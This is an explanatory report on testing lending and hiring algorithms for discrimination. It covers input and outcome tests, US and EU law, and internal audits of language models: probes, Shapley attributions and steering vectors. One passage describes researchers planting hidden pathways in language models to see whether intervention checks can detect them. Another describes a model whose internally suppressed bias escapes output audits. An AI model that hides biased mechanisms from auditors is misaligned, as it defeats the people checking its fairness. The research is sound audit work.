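3. Run a second regression to see whether the residual differs between groups: ε = β₀ + β₁ × female, where "female" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The input passes if β₁ is zero, allowing for chance.
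4. Stop using any input that fails.

They illustrate the test with twelve imagined applicants for a job that needs a strength of at least 60.

| | Strength of the men | Strength of the women |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the height requirement | 100, 90, 80, 70, 50, 40 | none |
| Fail the height requirement | none | 70, 60, 40, 30, 20, 10 |

Taller applicants do tend to be stronger. But two men get through without enough strength, and the requirement excludes two women who could do the job. A straight-line regression on these figures gives someone of average strength a 50% chance of meeting the requirement, plus about 1.1 percentage points for each extra point of strength. The men meet it 31 points more often than their strength predicts and the women 31 points less often, so height fails. (For pass-or-fail inputs like this one, Bartlett and colleagues prefer logistic regression, which keeps predictions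 between 0 and 1.)

An inaccurate input can still pass the test. In another version of the example, the prison measures muscle mass, which wrongly excludes one man and one woman and wrongly admits one of each. Because the errors affect men and women equally, the prison may use the measure, even if it ends up hiring more men because more of them are strong enough.

The researchers also simulated a prison that rejects anyone shorter than 5 feet 10 inches. The rule turned away 93% of female applicants and 61% of male applicants. Those rates don't show whether height is a fair input, because the simulated women were also weaker on average. When the researchers ran the test on the records of 800 simulated officers and accounted for strength, women met the height rule 35 percentage points less often than men. For muscle mass, the difference was about 1 point and could easily be due to chance.

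The first step can expose discrimination without a regression. Courts have accepted creditworthiness as a reason for unequal lending decisions, but a lender can also raise its profits by predicting which borrowers won't shop around for a better rate. According to Bartlett and colleagues, studies of lending generally find that minority borrowers pay more under this kind of pricing. An algorithm built to find such borrowers fails the first step regardless of how accurate its predictions are.

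### Mistakes in the target and the cut-off

The test depends on measuring the target accurately. Suppose the prison has no strength tests on record and uses managers' ratings instead, and the managers rate tall officers as stronger than they are. Height will then seem to reflect strength, and some of its unfair link with sex will disappear from the residual. Similarly, the invented lender's wrong labels make group B look less creditworthy than it is, so the test could treat part of the link between postcode and group as legitimate.

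Bartlett and colleagues show that a second measurement can expose biased ratings. They simulated managers who underrated women, and strong women most of all. When they tested the ratings as an input, with muscle mass as the target, the ratings failed. This check works even if the second measurement is imprecise, as long as someone knows it is unbiased.

An employer can also misuse an input that passes. A perfect strength test has no residual, so it passes at any cut-off the employer chooses. If the job requires a strength of 60 and the employer demands 80, the test will exclude women who could do the work. Bartlett and colleagues count this as a failure of the first step, because the job doesn't require a strength of 80.

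A federal appeals court dealt with a similar problem in *Lanning*, where applicants to a transit police force had to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. Officers never had to do this on duty, and the cut-off excluded a disproportionate number of women. The court held that a discriminatory cut-off must measure the minimum qualifications for the job. *Algorithmic Accountability*, an earlier draft by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, gives the example of a job in which workers must regularly lift 40 pounds. A single 70-pound lift predicts this with 90% accuracy but wrongly excludes many women, while a 50-pound lift is 85% accurate and has no disparate impact. If accuracy alone were a defense, an employer could keep the 70-pound test.

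Very large datasets create the opposite problem. With 2 million simulated officers, muscle mass failed the test because of a difference of 0.13 percentage points, although the researchers had designed it to be unbiased. They recommend checking the size of a difference as well as its statistical significance. That is sensible, but a regulator would then have to decide how much unexplained difference to allow, the same choice that Bartlett and colleagues find troubling in outcome tests.

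### What happens when a lender removes race?

The simplest rule about inputs is to leave out the protected attribute. Gillis tested this and two stricter rules on mortgage records from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which contain more than 40 facts about each loan and borrower. She simulated defaults by modelling which applications lenders had rejected and scaling the rejection rates to match public default statistics. She then trained an algorithm on 2,000 borrowers and used it to predict the default risk of 2,000 others. A lender could use these predictions to set interest rates.

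The simulated defaults limit what the experiment can show. If the lenders in the records rejected minority applicants unfairly, the simulation treats that unfairness as a higher risk of default. Gillis warns that her default figures don't describe real borrowers. They are more useful for showing what an algorithm can do with its inputs than for estimating the size of any price gap.

Although Gillis withheld race from the algorithm, it still predicted lower risks for White applicants, as a group, than for minority applicants. That alone doesn't prove that it inferred anyone's race, since the groups also differed in other ways. So she tested how well the remaining inputs predicted two other attributes that American lending law protects. A model could predict marital status with an AUC of 0.90, and whether someone was older than the local median with an AUC of 0.84. The pricing algorithm's inputs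 therefore still contained information about both, though these figures don't measure how much the algorithm used it.

Gillis also argues that leaving out a protected attribute can widen the gap between groups. Bartlett and colleagues, who are on the other side of the debate, illustrate this clearly in an appendix. They simulated 1,000 college graduates, half of them White, with the same range of aptitude in both groups. The White families were much richer. Performance at college depended only on aptitude, but admission test scores depended equally on aptitude and family wealth, because wealthier families could pay for preparation.

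About half of each group performed well enough to deserve admission. But a model that received only the test scores selected 465 White students and 13 non-White students. Adding race made the predictions much more accurate for both groups, because the model could then account for the same score reflecting more aptitude in a non-White student.

A college that used this second model would be treating applicants differently because of race, which is disparate treatment. As a compromise, some scholars suggest training the model with race and then entering the same average value for race for every applicant when the model makes decisions. That would achieve almost nothing in this example, because the test score would be the only input that varies between applicants. They would stay in the same order and the cut-off would hardly move. The method can do more when a model has several inputs, because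 including race in training changes how much weight each one gets.

Removing race doesn't always hurt the disadvantaged group. In Coots and colleagues' study of personal loans, adding race and sex to the model would have reduced approvals of Black applicants. A regulator can't tell in advance whether removing race will widen or narrow the gap between groups, and would have to compare the model's decisions with and without it.

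### What about removing proxies, or most of the inputs?

A stricter rule would also remove proxies. Gillis argues that nobody has found a workable way to identify them, and that an algorithm can predict a protected attribute more accurately from a combination of ordinary facts than from a classic proxy such as a postcode. Bartlett and colleagues would answer that their test does identify proxies, because it rejects any input that predicts a person's group beyond what the target can explain.

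Their definition is clear, but applying it can make decisions less accurate. In the college example, the admission test fails because White students score much higher than non-White students with the same performance. The college would have to stop using it, even though students with higher scores tend to perform better within each group. Bartlett and colleagues accept the loss of accuracy and argue that a ban gives organisations a reason to look for a better measure, much as the Supreme Court pointed the prison towards a strength test. But a better measure may not exist, or may cost too much to collect.

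The strictest rule would allow only a short list of approved inputs. Gillis compared an algorithm that used every input except race with a simple regression on four inputs: housing costs relative to income, total debt payments relative to income, loan length, and whether the interest rate was fixed. The simple model's predictions were closer together, so borrowers would pay more similar prices. The full model separated people more sharply, which can turn a difference between groups into a larger difference in price. She did not measure racial gaps in this comparison.

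A short list could therefore narrow price gaps but also shut some people out of credit. Gillis points out that a traditional credit score counts mortgage payments but not rent paid on time, which disadvantages minority borrowers because they are more likely to rent. A lender restricted to traditional inputs couldn't correct for this. She cites a CFPB finding that one algorithmic lender's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model and charged 16% lower rates on average. Those figures cover all applicants, so they support her point about access to credit but don't show that the gap between groups shrank.

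### Can anyone judge an input on its own?

Suppose half of each group rents and half has a phone contract. In group A, the renters have contracts and the owners don't, while in group B it is the other way round. Renting and having a contract are each equally common in both groups, so both inputs could pass the Input Accountability Test. But knowing both facts about a person is enough to identify their group, and a flexible algorithm could use them to give the two groups different scores.

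Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the test for simple, linear models, and suggest repeating it on transformations of the inputs. For a model with 100 inputs, testing every pair would take 4,950 tests, and testing every set of three another 161,700. At the usual 5% significance level, about 250 of the pairs would fail by chance even if none were connected with the protected group.

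Bartlett and colleagues also reply to a related objection from Gillis and Jann Spiess, who trained the same kind of model on different samples of data and found that it chose different variables each time. Bartlett and colleagues note that a lender eventually settles on one model, and that an auditor can examine the variables in that model. This is true, but the auditor can't tell from a fixed list of inputs what their combinations do.

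An auditor could test the combination itself by treating the model's final score or decision as a single input. For the invented lender, the regression would predict approval from repayment. The model approves 70% of all repayers and 10% of all non-repayers. Group A's approval rate is 4 percentage points higher than those figures predict and group B's is 4 points lower, so the decision fails by 8 points. This gives the auditor a usable result for the whole model, but the input test has become an outcome test, because she is comparing how often the lender approves people in each group who repay and people who don't.

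It has also inherited the conflict between fairness criteria that divided ProPublica and Northpointe. Suppose a credit score is calibrated, which makes each group's average score equal to its repayment rate. When the auditor predicts the score from repayment, the difference that remains between two groups is:

unexplained difference = (1 − R²) × difference in repayment rates

Here R² is the share of the variation in repayment that the score explains. If 60% of one group and 48% of another repay, and R² is 0.3, the unexplained difference is 0.7 × 12, or 8.4 percentage points. With enough data, every calibrated score will fail the test unless it predicts perfectly or the groups repay at the same rate. Bartlett and colleagues could defend this result, since repayers in the second group get lower scores on average than repayers in the first, which is the kind of penalty they want to prevent.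 But a regulator that adopted the test would be rejecting calibration as a defence, and should say so.

### Can an outcome test avoid questions about inputs?

Gillis proposes that regulators run empirical tests on the prices an algorithm sets. One test would show whether "similarly situated" borrowers from different groups pay different prices. Another would show whether a new pricing method makes existing disparities larger or smaller. These tests are easier to run on an algorithm than on a loan officer, because a regulator can apply the same pricing rule to as many borrowers as it likes.

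Much depends on who counts as similarly situated. Suppose 100 of the invented lender's applicants in group A and 300 in group B live in districts it considers risky.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Risky districts | 14 of 100 (14%) | 42 of 300 (14%) |
| Other districts | 486 of 900 (54%) | 378 of 700 (54%) |
| All applicants | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

When the regulator compares people who live in the same kind of district, she finds that the lender approves both groups at the same rate. When she ignores districts, the approval rates differ by 8 points. She can't determine which comparison is right by collecting more data on approvals. She has to decide whether a person's district is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, which is a question about an input.

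An outcome test still makes her job easier, because she has to justify only the few characteristics she uses to define similar borrowers and doesn't have to assess the lender's other inputs. She could also define similar borrowers as those who repay, which would avoid the argument about districts. But lenders see repayment only for the people they approve, and their records may be wrong. Bartlett and colleagues' test needs the same repayment data, so it has no advantage here.

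Comparing a new algorithm with an older method has a different weakness, because the algorithm could improve on a very unfair system and still be unfair. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a new product may care more about whether minority borrowers would be better off with it.

Bartlett and colleagues object to outcome tests on legal grounds. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because they differed by race. The Court saw no real dispute that the exam was related to the job, and treated the city's decision as discrimination against the people who had passed. Bartlett and colleagues infer that a company would break the law if it adjusted an algorithm's results by race to make them more equal.

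This is a strong argument against using a different cut-off for each race but a much weaker one against measuring outcomes, because a lender that finds a gap can respond by correcting its labels or dropping a variable for everyone. A plaintiff in a disparate impact case also has to start by measuring outcomes.

Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that good inputs can still lead to an unjust result. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some hospitals planned to allocate scarce ventilators using scores that predicted patients' survival. A history of diabetes might predict survival equally well for everyone and so pass their test. But diabetes is more common among Black Americans, who would therefore get fewer ventilators. Someone would have to count who gets the ventilators to notice this. Bartlett and colleagues suggest reconsidering the hospital's goal, with advice from the communities affected,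 and treating that as a separate decision from whether the inputs are biased.

### What American law now requires

The federal government has moved away from judging outcomes. In April 2025, the White House issued Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. NCLC connects the CFPB's new lending rule to this order. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote the three-step test for employment into law in 1991, so a worker can still sue an employer and begin with selection rates. The order mainly affects whether a federal agency will help with the case.

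Losing agency enforcement matters most where individuals can't sue. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs can't bring disparate impact claims under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers discrimination in health care. A patient harmed by software like the programme Obermeyer and colleagues studied would depend on agencies to enforce the disparate impact rule, and the order tells them to stop.

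In lending, the CFPB changed the rule itself, removing an "effects test" that dated from 1977. The agency maintains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, doesn't allow claims based on effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the Act.

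The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and many car loans, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, so mortgage lenders have a legal reason to count approvals by race, but credit card companies may no longer have one under federal law.

The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026) describes the practical effect as a shift in legal risk from statistical outcomes to how lenders make and document their decisions. This shift favours examining the inputs and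 the paperwork behind them, such as a memo explaining why a lender chose to score postcodes.

Neither of the scholars' tests could prove intent. A challenger could use the Input Accountability Test to show that a postcode carried more information about race than creditworthiness explains, but she would also need evidence that the lender used it for that reason. Gillis's *The Input Fallacy* argues that even claims of disparate treatment now require an analysis of outcomes, because checking the list of inputs can't reveal whether an algorithm has reconstructed a protected attribute.

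State laws differ too. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone isn't enough to show that intent. A company covered by the act therefore has more reason to document its purposes than to measure outcomes. An Illinois law that took effect on the same day forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers or applicants, which gives them a reason to measure outcomes. It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, so they need to check their inputs as well. Among the states that still recognise disparate impact in lending, Consumer Finance Monitor singles out New Jersey.

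### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on data. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems trained on data, including software for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness. Developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on, and as complete and free of errors as possible.

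A developer can't check whether its data represent different ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them, and European privacy law restricts collecting that information. Article 10 therefore lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they follow certain safeguards. With the same data, a developer can also measure some outcomes, such as differences in error rates between groups.

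The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. One of these is prEN 18283, a draft European standard on managing bias in AI systems. If the EU formally adopts such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Article 10 leaves developers to decide what counts as "sufficiently representative", so the standard may strongly influence what they measure.

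Outcomes still matter under Europe's older equality laws, which prohibit indirect discrimination, a concept similar to disparate impact. A lender whose data satisfy Article 10 could therefore still face a claim over its decisions.

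## What can be measured inside a model?

A list of inputs shows that the invented lender uses postcodes, but not how much they affect its decisions. An auditor can read this from the weights of a simple scoring model, but in a neural network she has to experiment on the activations, and the results are harder to interpret.

### Reading the weights

Suppose the lender's model adds up an applicant's facts and subtracts 0.8 if the applicant lives in a district it considers risky. It then converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

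score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−sum))

An applicant with a sum of 1.0 before the deduction would score 0.73. Living in a risky district lowers the sum to 0.2 and the score to 0.55. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.6, it would reject this applicant solely because of the postcode. Someone with a sum of 3.0 would drop only from 0.95 to 0.90 and would still be approved.

The auditor doesn't need any test cases to find this weight, and it's the same for every applicant. With the lender's records, she can also work out how much the postcode contributes to the difference between groups. In the lender's test data, 10% of group A and 30% of group B live in risky districts, so:

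contribution of postcode = −0.8 × (0.30 − 0.10) = −0.16

The postcode lowers group B's average sum by 0.16 relative to group A's. If she repeats the calculation for every input, the contributions add up to the difference between the groups' average sums.

However, the weight doesn't show whether the deduction is justified. Training would produce a negative weight if people in those districts really default more often, but also if the lender's records wrongly list some of them as defaulters.

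A small weight can also mislead. Its size depends on the input's units, so recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars makes the weight on income 1,000 times larger without changing anyone's score. And when inputs are correlated, training may split the weight between them "somewhat arbitrarily", as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) puts it. If most people in the risky districts rent, a model could put little weight on the postcode and more on renting, with much the same result.

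### Dividing a score among the inputs

Many models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can read from a list of weights. Feature attribution tries to make them readable by giving each input a share of the credit or blame for a particular score. A popular method uses Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The program starts with the model's average output, reveals the applicant's facts one at a time and records how much each fact changes the expected output. It does this for every possible order and averages the changes:

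Shapley value of a fact = average over all orders of [v(earlier facts plus this one) − v(earlier facts)]

Here v is the output to expect from the model when only those facts are known. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, explain that for a model that simply adds up its inputs, one version of the method reduces to:

attribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

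One in five of the lender's test applicants lives in a risky district. The postcode's attribution is −0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = −0.64 for applicants who live there and +0.16 for everyone else.

The difficulty is deciding what to assume about the facts not yet revealed. The "interventional" version fills them in with values from randomly chosen other applicants, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. The "conditional" version uses only values that are plausible given the facts already revealed. When inputs are correlated, the two versions can give different results on whether an input matters at all.

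Suppose the auditor adds the applicant's group to the explanation, although the model never receives it. The interventional version gives the group an attribution of zero. In the conditional version, if the program reveals the group before the postcode, learning that someone belongs to group B raises the chance that they live in a risky district from 20% to 30%, which changes the expected sum by −0.08. If the program reveals the postcode first, learning the group changes nothing. The average of the two is −0.04, so the conditional version attributes part of a low score to the group.

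Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a model that predicted deaths from health records without using body mass index. The conditional version still gave body mass index some importance, because the index is correlated with inputs such as waist measurement. They suggest this could help auditors find a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute its designers left out, but note that checking the correlations directly would also work.

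For a refused applicant, the interventional version is more useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model on loans from LendingClub, an American lending site, and replaced each applicant's facts with average values, starting with those the explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they followed the interventional ranking, because the conditional one attributed importance to facts that the model hardly used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites one group of researchers that recommends the interventional version for almost every purpose and another that rejects it for risk management because it tests the model on implausible cases.

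An auditor looking for redlining might reasonably choose the conditional version, but the −0.04 doesn't prove that the lender discriminates, because it would be the same whether the postcode was a pretext or a genuine measure of risk. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that dividing attribution between race and a ZIP code can mislead people about the source of discrimination.

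Rankings of inputs can also change when a lender retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. One model may rely mainly on income and another, equally accurate, mainly on the ratio. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them unless it declares a tie. Caraker and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties.

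This matters less to an auditor who only wants to describe the model in use, but a lender could retrain its model until postcode ranked low and then publish that ranking.

### Does a network contain the information, or use it?

A neural network may compute thousands of activations for each applicant, and no single one need stand for race or sex. To find out whether the activations contain such information, researchers train a probe, a small second model that tries to predict the attribute from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, gives the usual form:

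predicted attribute = g(W × activations + b)

Researchers fit the numbers W and b using examples whose attribute they know. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain information about the attribute. If it fails, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to detect it.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Suppose a lending network computes two numbers for each applicant. The first is 2 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B, and the second measures ability to repay. If the network calculates its score from the second number alone, a probe could identify every applicant's group from the first number, but setting that number to 1 for everybody would change no decisions. Only an intervention, which means changing an activation and watching the output, can show whether the decision depends on what the probe found.

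*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed that a probe can detect information that barely affects a model's predictions. The researchers studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers then deleted every direction in the activations that let a probe do better than guessing. BERT's accuracy at predicting words barely changed, from 94.0% to 94.2%.

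Deleting information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5%, so losing the parts of speech caused only part of the drop. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much the deletion reduced BERT's accuracy. Six is a small sample, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries at an earlier stage than the one altered. Still, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) also found that networks encode properties they don't need for their task.

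An auditor who can predict applicants' race from a lending model's activations has a reason to run an intervention. When Karvonen and Marks removed race and gender directions from hiring models, the gaps between groups in the models' decisions shrank, which is evidence that the decisions depended on those directions.

### The steering audit

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, turned this kind of intervention into an audit that produces a score. Instead of only removing an attribute, they vary it inside the model and measure how the decision responds. The audit has four steps:

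1. Find a direction in the activations that tracks the attribute. For gender, the researchers used sentences that ChatGPT had written to reflect gender stereotypes. For race, they used texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English. Each text counted according to how strongly the model itself linked it to one side, and they measured its activations relative to the average for neutral texts.
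2. Remove any explicit mention of the attribute from the test case, then move its activations to a neutral point on the direction.
3. Shift the activations along the direction by eleven different amounts, from one end of the range to the other, and record the output each time.
4. Fit a straight line to the outputs. Its slope is the sensitivity score.

Let h be the activations for an application, h₀ the average for neutral texts and u the direction, with a length of 1. The altered activations are:

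h′ = h − [(h − h₀)·u]u + λv

The subtraction brings the application to the neutral point, much as Karvonen and Marks's edit did. The vector v points the same way as u, but the researchers rescale it to match the range of associations the model shows. For gender, λ runs from −1 at the male end to 1 at the female end. The score is then:

sensitivity score = change in output ÷ change in λ

Suppose the chance of a bad credit rating is 45% when λ is −1, 40% when it is 0 and 35% when it is 1. The score is −5 points, meaning a shift towards the female end makes a bad rating less likely. A model insensitive to the shift would score zero. The auditor has to decide how far from zero is acceptable.

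### Four simulated decisions

Cyberey and colleagues applied the audit to four tasks and compared it with paired tests:

- In the credit task, the model rated 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset as good or bad risks. The paired test stated that the applicant was male or female.
- In the court task, the only evidence was a transcript of something the defendant had said, in one of the two dialects. The model chose between conviction and acquittal, and separately between life imprisonment and death.
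- In the admissions task, the model decided whether to accept a student based on grades, activities, recommendation letters and a first name.
- In the medical task, it answered exam questions about patients whose gender or ethnicity varied.

The table gives some of the credit and conviction results in percentage points. A positive number means more bad credit ratings for women than for men, or more convictions for Black speakers than for White ones. The last column shows the results of repeating the audit with directions derived from different texts, in which people wrote as themselves or as someone of another race.

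| Decision | Model | Paired test | Steering | Steering, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad credit rating | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.8 |
| Bad credit rating | Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Bad credit rating | Fin-Llama3 | 1.1 | −3.7 | −2.2 |
| Conviction | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Conviction | Ministral-8B | −0.3 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Conviction | Saul-7B | 2.9 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

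Llama-3.1-8B seemed almost unaffected by gender in the paired credit test, but steering showed a sensitivity of about 5 points, to the disadvantage of men. Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, had a gap of about 3 points in the paired test and a sensitivity of about 20 points under steering. For admissions and medicine, both methods gave results below 1 point for most models, so steering doesn't find bias everywhere.

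The steering score and the paired-test result aren't on the same scale. The steering score is the change for one unit of λ, which is half the distance between the two ends, so a score of 5 implies a difference of about 10 points from end to end. The score also depends on the length of v, so doubling v would double it. The comparison shows that the model responds to the direction, but it doesn't show that the paired test missed six-sevenths of Llama's bias.

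### Evidence that steering finds real bias

The best evidence comes from a second paired test, in which Cyberey and colleagues put first names into the credit applications instead of stating the applicant's sex. When they used only the most strongly male and female names, Llama's gap grew from 0.7 to 4.3 points, close to the steering result. Fin-Llama3 had rated women as worse risks when the application stated their sex, but with names it rated them as better risks, as steering had indicated.

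Names with a higher share of girls in American birth records also tended to move the activations further towards the female end of the direction, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82.

But the agreement for Llama depends on a narrow set of names. When the researchers added names that were slightly less one-sided, though still more than 90% male or female, the gap fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. The most one-sided names may also suggest a different age, class or ethnicity from the others. The experiment also found the bias without access to the model's activations, so a better choice of names would have improved the paired test, though steering gave the researchers a reason to look for better names.

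They also checked whether steering had disturbed the model's use of other facts. For each input, they calculated a Sobol' index, the share of the variation in the output that the input explains by itself:

index = variance of the average output at each value of the input ÷ total variance of the output

For Llama, credit history had an index of 0.33 before steering and 0.34 during it. Across all four models, steering changed the indices of the five most influential inputs by at most 0.01, whereas adding names changed one index by 0.07. This suggests that steering isolated gender from the financial facts better than the names did.

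### Which direction is race?

Saul-7B's result is much less reliable. Its score fell from 19.7 to 4.6 when the researchers used the second race direction. They attribute the drop to the two directions coming from different layers of the network and having different scales. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the size of the score depends heavily on technical choices. However, with both directions, a shift towards the Black end made conviction more likely.

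A third test of Saul gave the opposite result. When the prompt stated the speaker's race, the model convicted Black speakers 14.7 points less often than White ones. The first direction came from texts in two dialects, so it may reflect informal speech, or the model's associations with a dialect, as well as race. A model could treat speakers of a dialect harshly and still favour a defendant whose prompt says he is Black. To find out how Saul would treat defendants, a court would first have to decide whether to give the model transcripts, stated races or both.

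*Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that language models represent race and ethnicity across many internal units, some for group labels and others for associated places or languages. A single direction may capture some of these and miss others. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering a model along many different directions can produce the same change in behaviour, so the change doesn't prove that any one of them represents a particular concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a steering direction a "control handle". An auditor who finds one can use it to change the model's decisions, but needs more evidence to claim that the model normally reaches its decisions that way.

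### Does a steered application match any real applicant?

A woman's loan application may differ from a man's in occupation, working hours and credit history as well as sex. Steering changes activations along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged, so it may produce a combination of activations that no real application would. Interventional feature attribution has the same weakness.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested three common kinds of intervention, including one that uses the average difference between two groups. All of them pushed activations outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. This is harmless if the unusual part has no effect on later layers, but it's a serious problem if that part activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, because the auditor would then be measuring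 a bias that no applicant could encounter.

To test whether such cases could be detected, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted artificial pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test sentences but could become active during an intervention. Measuring how close the altered activations were to natural ones didn't identify which interventions had worked through a planted pathway. In the task about gendered pronouns, two standard distance measures did worse than chance. So an auditor can't rule out the problem just by showing that the steered activations look normal.

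The results for unmodified models were more reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units behaving unusually. For Qwen2.5-7B, which Cyberey and colleagues also audited, the figure was about 30% in one grammar task, but only when the researchers excluded the genuine signal before searching for an effect. None of these tests involved loans or trials, and the check can miss unusual combinations of units that each look normal.

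The size of the change made to a model's activations also matters. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) had Gemma-3-12B decide on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the name. It approved 27.27% of applicants with White-sounding names and 27.13% of those with Black-sounding names. They then averaged the difference in activations between the two versions and added a multiple of it to the model's activations for 32 approved applications with White-sounding names. In some middle layers, this turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Subtracting a multiple of the difference for refused applications with Black-sounding names produced few approvals.

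The researchers conclude that the model contains a hidden bias that it normally suppresses, and that auditing its outputs is therefore not enough. But to flip nearly all the decisions using the difference measured at the same layer, they had to add 40 times the average difference between a Black-sounding and a White-sounding name, far more than any applicant's name would produce. As a placebo, they repeated the test with pairs of names from the same racial group, which flipped far fewer decisions. However, the differences within those pairs were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number changed the model's internal state less.

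The effect varied between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best on applications with Black-sounding names. When steered, Llama-3.1-8B often gave neither of the two permitted answers. The researchers also searched Gemma with sparse autoencoders, tools that try to break activations into recognisable concepts, and found no feature for race. Someone who used only that tool might have concluded that the model had no information about race.

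Gemma's mortgage decisions are better evidence of how it treats these applicants than the steering result is. The steering result is a useful warning that the equal treatment might not hold if the model or the task changes, so the lender has reason to repeat the paired test after every such change.

### What an internal audit would find at the lender

An auditor who reads the invented lender's weights can find the 0.8 deduction before the lender refuses anyone. An outcome audit would need hundreds of decisions to detect the resulting gap. If the lender used a neural network, a probe might show that the network had inferred applicants' groups from a combination of harmless-looking facts, such as renting a home and having a phone contract. An intervention could then test whether the scores depended on that inference. Steering can also reveal sensitivity to cues that the designer of a paired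 test didn't think to vary, and it doesn't require knowing any real applicant's race or sex.

The same auditor would not find the 60 repayers recorded as defaulters, because a weight learned from bad labels looks like any other. She also couldn't see who was deterred from applying, where the lender sets its threshold or how often loan officers overrule the model. A steering audit of a model like the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied might find no sensitivity to race, even though choosing cost as the label caused harm.

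## Do measurements inside a model predict biased decisions?

An auditor examining a neural network that scores loan applicants might find that she can tell from its activations which applicants are women, that it associates women with missed repayments, or that it gives women lower scores than otherwise identical men. Only the last is a biased decision. A network can encode a person's sex without associating it with anything, and it can contain a stereotype that never affects a score. Its decisions can also be biased in the opposite direction from the usual stereotype, as those of the hiring models that favoured women were. For years, many researchers measured stereotypes inside models and assumed that biased decisions would follow.

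### Association tests on word embeddings

Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent word meanings, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings. Researchers usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses these cosines to measure stereotyping.

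To test for gender stereotypes about jobs, a researcher picks some stereotypically male jobs, an equal number of stereotypically female jobs, and two sets of gendered words, such as "he, him" and "she, her". For each job she calculates:

s = average cosine with the male words − average cosine with the female words

She then compares the two sets of jobs:

effect size = (average s of the male jobs − average s of the female jobs) ÷ standard deviation of s across all the jobs

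Here is an invented example with four jobs.

| Job | Similarity to male words | Similarity to female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Builder | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Secretary | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Nurse | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The male jobs average 0.2 and the female jobs −0.2. The standard deviation is 0.22, so the effect size is 0.4 ÷ 0.22, or about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2.

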